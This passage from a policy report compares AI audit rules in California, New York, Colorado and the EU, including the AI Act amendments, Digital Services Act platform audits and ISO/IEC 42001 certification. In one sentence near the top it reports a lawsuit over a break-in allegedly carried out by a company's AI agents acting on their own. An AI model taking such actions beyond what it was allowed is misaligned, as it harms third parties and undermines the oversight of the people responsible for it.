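An auditor who checked a company only against the two state laws could therefore ignore emotional dependence on chatbots. The EU code would give the auditor more to check, but it covers such harms only partly.

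The rules also differ in how much they rely on outsiders. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess serious risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York takes a similar approach. The EU code calls for companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

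The White House accord calls for an auditor but has no penalties. California's law doesn't require an auditor, but the state can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework. If an auditor working under the accord found that a company had skipped a test promised in its framework, that finding might have legal consequences in California. This could make the audit more effective, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in the framework or to keep the auditor's report confidential.

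Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs cite California's frontier AI law to argue that a company can't excuse itself by saying its AI agents acted on their own.

### What a model audit tells a hospital or an employer

Suppose a hospital buys software that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records, and an employer buys software that uses the same model to rank job applicants. Brundage and colleagues expect audits of the model to help customers like these. The customers wouldn't each have to investigate the developer, and could point to the audit as evidence that they had taken reasonable care. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

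Some findings do apply across uses. If an auditor establishes that the developer protects customers' data and tests new versions before release, the hospital and the employer both benefit, and neither could have established this alone. If the auditor shows that the model sometimes invents facts when it summarises a long document, every hospital using it has a reason to check for the same fault.

Reassuring findings about performance are less useful. Suppose the auditor reports that the model keeps 98% of the important facts when it summarises a document. A doctor who needs five facts from a patient's record will get all five only if the model keeps every one. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

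0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 90%

so about one summary in ten will leave something out. The hospital's records may also be longer or messier than the auditor's test documents, and its doctors may or may not check the originals. Only a test at the hospital can measure these effects.

The employer is in a similar position. An auditor might find that the model gives men and women the same average score on a standard set of applications. The impact ratio would still depend on who applied, how the software described the job to the model, and how many applicants the employer interviewed. An AAL-1 report on cyberattacks would be even less relevant because, however good it was, it couldn't show that the employer had taken reasonable care over discrimination.

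A customer also has to know that the audit covered the model it uses. Developers run many versions at once and sometimes give large customers different safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the version and settings it covers, and to lapse after an important change. They concede that there is no agreement yet on which changes are important. A small update could worsen the model's medical summaries without changing the risk of cyberattacks, so the hospital may need to repeat its own test even if the developer's certificate remains valid.

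Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and can't do. The Transparency chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is meant to help developers comply. The information could help a hospital's supplier decide what to test, but it isn't independent evidence because the developer wrote it.

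Brundage and colleagues' plan may not cover the supplier itself. It applies to companies that build frontier models or significantly extend what those models can do, for example by letting them use new tools. A software firm that only connects an existing model to patients' records might not qualify, even though it writes the model's instructions and decides which records the model receives. The hospital should therefore ask the firm which version of the model it uses, what the developer's audit covered and what the firm has changed since, and then have someone test the finished product on the hospital's own records.

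## Should audit duties be set sector by sector or for all AI at once?

The same general-purpose model can be used in a hospital's record system, an employer's hiring software and a landlord's tenant-screening tool. New York City's audit law applies only to hiring, and no medical regulator will look at the landlord's tool. Lawmakers who want outside checks on all three can write a rule for each sector or one rule for all uses of AI. The European Union and Colorado each passed a general law, then rewrote parts of it in 2026, before its duties for high-risk systems had taken effect.

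### What each approach offers

A general rule can reach uses that no sector law covers. Software that screens tenants raises much the same question about bias as software that ranks job applicants, yet only the hiring tool needs a bias audit in New York. Sector laws can also leave gaps within their own sector. In the United States, for example, some software for doctors falls outside device regulation. A legislature that waits to see how people use a new kind of AI before regulating it may also leave them unprotected for years.

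A general rule might also create a single auditing profession. A small sector can't keep many specialists busy, whereas Gujarat had 42 firms to choose from when it assigned auditors at random. If the rules on independence, records and verdicts were the same everywhere, an audit firm could train its staff once, and readers would only have to learn once what a "pass" means.

The main advantage of a sector rule is that it can specify what the auditor should measure. A selection ratio of 0.8 is meaningful in hiring but not for a sepsis alert, so a law that covers both has to use words like "appropriate" that someone else must define. A sector rule can also draw on existing records, such as the race data that mortgage lenders collect, and on a regulator that knows the industry. Bank examiners, for example, have already seen many credit models and have power over the banks.

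Even a sector rule with an exact formula can fall short. New York City had one, but employers could easily argue that it didn't cover them, and the city hardly enforced it. A general rule has a further problem because somebody has to turn its broad requirements into tests, which has taken much longer than planned in the EU.

### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets one list of requirements for "high-risk" AI, covering matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it affects the safety of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law. The maker can often do the conformity assessment itself.

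| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | The maker | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces | The maker, if official standards exist and it has followed them in full; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | August 2, 2028 |
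| Machinery | Whoever machinery law requires | August 2, 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set these dates when it amended the act in July. The rules for listed uses would otherwise have applied from August 2026 and those for products from August 2027.

For hiring and credit, the general law requires no third-party audit. The act's original text, which the website Springlex reproduces, requires the makers of every listed kind of system except biometrics to follow an internal procedure, and the amendments did not change that rule. The maker checks its own quality management and technical documents, then declares that the system complies. Regulators can investigate later, but nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale. By contrast, an employer in New York needs an independent auditor for the same kind of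 hiring tool.

When a notified body does get involved, Annex VII of the act lets it see the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the model. New York's auditors have no such rights. As with medical devices, the maker usually chooses and pays the notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

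The amendments also treat a small group of systems differently. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI embedded in the largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission will assign it to a notified body, which will act on the Commission's behalf and bill the company. The Gujarat evidence supports a similar arrangement where there are too few auditors to assign by lottery. Unfortunately, the Commission's arrangement will mostly affect biometrics, because few of the other systems the AI Office supervises will need an outside assessment.

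### What happens if the standards are late

The act leaves the details to "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a maker who follows one complies with the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The law's breadth probably contributed to the delays, because the standards have to work for both exam-marking software and medical scanners.

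The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, so the rules could now start before the standards exist.

Another delay to the standards would affect systems differently. A company selling face recognition would have no standard to follow, so it would need an assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body. Some product makers would also lose the option of assessing themselves, because they may do so only if they have applied standards or official specifications covering all the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The delay would do the most damage where no outsider checks the system. A maker of hiring software, for example, would still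 assess itself, but with no standard defining an appropriate level of accuracy.

Many systems may also go unassessed for a long time. A company that begins selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers after the rules start, and needs an assessment only once it significantly changes the design. It could therefore put off a redesign that would make the tool fairer, to avoid an assessment.

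Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly gained time. She objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want more outside audits think it demands too little, but they too can object that the delay left the rules on self-assessment largely unchanged.

### Products that already have a regulator

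For most regulated products, the AI Act adds its requirements to the existing procedure. A notified body that examines a medical device, for example, will check the AI requirements at the same time. The amendments confirm that a product doesn't need an outside assessor just because it contains AI.

Parliament wanted to go further and leave AI in all these products to their own sector laws. According to Cuatrecasas, the final text did this only for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. For other products, it has until August 2027 to identify where sector law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that makers don't have to meet both sets of requirements.

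Under the European Union's AI Act, a notified body may assess only the kinds of system for which the authorities have designated it, so there is no single auditing profession. The EU's new list of codes classifies systems both by the law that covers the product and by the type of AI technology. A body could therefore qualify to assess one technology in medical devices but not in toys. Bodies that already assess products must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, about six months before the product rules begin. Where product law allows it, one application covers both designations. This system seems a sensible compromise, since assessors share some technical knowledge but still have to know the product.

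### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms had no established system of compulsory audits when the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company picks the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. The company must respond to the auditor's recommendations and publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

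The worst problem with New York's law is that a missing audit might just mean that the employer doesn't use a covered tool. The Commission avoids this by publishing a list of the platforms that the rules cover, so if one of them fails to publish a report on time, anyone can see that it has broken the law.

As Terzis and colleagues had feared, large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first round of audits, published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

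The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several large platforms received a negative opinion in the first round even though their auditors found they met most duties. A reader can't tell from the overall opinion alone whether a platform failed to protect children or left some details out of its advertising archive.

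The auditors had clear criteria for some duties and almost none for others. The law lists what the advertising archive must contain, including who paid for each advertisement and how many people it reached, so an auditor can check a sample. But platforms must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections, public health and minors. The law doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so auditors had to develop their own criteria. This probably explains some of the inconsistency that *Beyond the Checkbox* found between reports. A law for one sector can be as vague as a law for all sectors if nobody has worked out what to measure.

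Regulators' later findings can be used to check auditors' conclusions, but the Commission's case against X is a poor test because it began too early. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and gave X its preliminary findings in July 2024, both before the first audit reports came out. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading "verified" badges, its advertising archive and the obstacles it created for researchers who wanted data. The audits were therefore not the first to identify these problems. A fairer test would compare an auditor's conclusion with a later decision on the same duty in the same year. Even then, the two might differ only because the auditor and the Commission had read a vague duty differently.

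The general AI law now relies partly on these sector audits. For AI embedded in a very large platform, the European Union's amending regulation makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessment, although the AI Office can still investigate. The regulation also allows regulators to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company could therefore keep confidential evidence from one investigation out of the other, which weakens the case for combining them.

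### What an ISO certificate shows

Companies in any sector can also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It describes an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to identify risks, assess how its systems could affect people, put someone in charge and keep reviewing the results. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the routines.

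A certificate is evidence that the management system existed and met the standard when the certifier examined it, not that any particular tool works. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or impact ratio, and the organisation chooses many of its own objectives. An employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 could still qualify if it measured the ratio, recorded the risk and followed a suitable process for deciding what to do. Another employer could fail for lack of documents even though its tool was much fairer.

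The certificate is still useful to someone who plans to audit the tool, because a certified organisation is more likely to have kept test results and a record of changes. The buyer should also check which parts of the organisation the certificate covers, since a company can have one division certified and leave out the rest.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems, which requires them to be impartial and bars them from certifying a system they recently helped design. The newer standard adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know and how much time they should spend on an audit. This should make certificates from different certifiers easier to compare. But the company still chooses and pays the certifier, and even an expert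 certifier examines the management system, not the accuracy of each tool.

A law that refers to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore shouldn't treat the certificate as proof of fair results. Colorado's first general AI law came fairly close to doing so. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that companies using high-risk AI needed a reasonable programme for managing the risk of discrimination, and that ISO/IEC 42001 was one benchmark for what counted as reasonable.

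### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed that law in 2024, but it never took effect. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted at the time that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI might delay the new law too (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its starting date as January 1, 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

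The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that influence decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It requires neither an audit nor an impact assessment. The organisation using the tool must tell people about it beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

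Colorado's law covers far more tools than New York's. It applies to a tool if its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, while New York exempts software that carries less weight than a recruiter's opinion. However, Colorado does not require audits of the tools it covers, and New York requires them for too few tools.

California has rules that start on the same day, but they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. One exception covers a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer who relies on this exception has a reason to test whether the tool picks capable people, which New York's audits don't cover.

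Colorado's law also relaxes its requirements where an older regulator exists. Insurers covered by the state's 2021 insurance law automatically comply for their insurance business. Most of the law doesn't apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, or to health care providers and health insurers except when they make employment decisions. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as it contains the information Colorado's law calls for. The general rule will therefore matter most in fields like employment and housing.

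Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if a fix is possible, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the budget year ending in June 2027, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but this is still very little for seven sectors, given that New York City struggled to enforce a law that covered one.

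The detailed rules were still unfinished in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least another year on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise isn't binding and that the draft doesn't define the phrase. The Chamber also wants a narrower test for when a tool influences a decision. That would reduce the burden on companies but could recreate New York's loophole.

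Some parts of the law could help auditors anyway. Developers must record which version of a tool they supplied and what they changed, and keep those records for at least three years. Companies also can't use contracts to make others pay for their share of the blame in a discrimination case, so both the developer and the company using the tool have a reason to find out whether it discriminates.

### Dividing the work

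A general law is the better place for rules that don't depend on what the tool does, such as who counts as independent, how long companies keep records, what access auditors get, and where they publish their reports. It can also remove legal obstacles that affect every sector. Under the amended AI Act, companies in any field may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original act gave this permission only to the makers of high-risk systems. But the amended act also says that no other party may access the data. Read literally, this condition could keep out a third-party auditor, who might then have to work from tables of counts that the company produced. An exception for auditors bound to secrecy would fix this without letting the data spread.

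Sector regulators should decide what to measure, which groups to compare and what result is good enough. They are also better placed to make lenders run experiments that reveal missing outcomes. Companies will object to answering to two authorities, but the EU's combined procedure for regulated products is a reasonable way to limit the extra work.

Some uses have no specialist regulator to do this. For the landlord's screening tool, a general law could require the vendor to keep each version and give an outside auditor access to it. The auditor could publish approval rates for each group and the share of approved tenants who later paid their rent, without passing or failing the tool. A housing authority could set a threshold once it had seen results from several tools.
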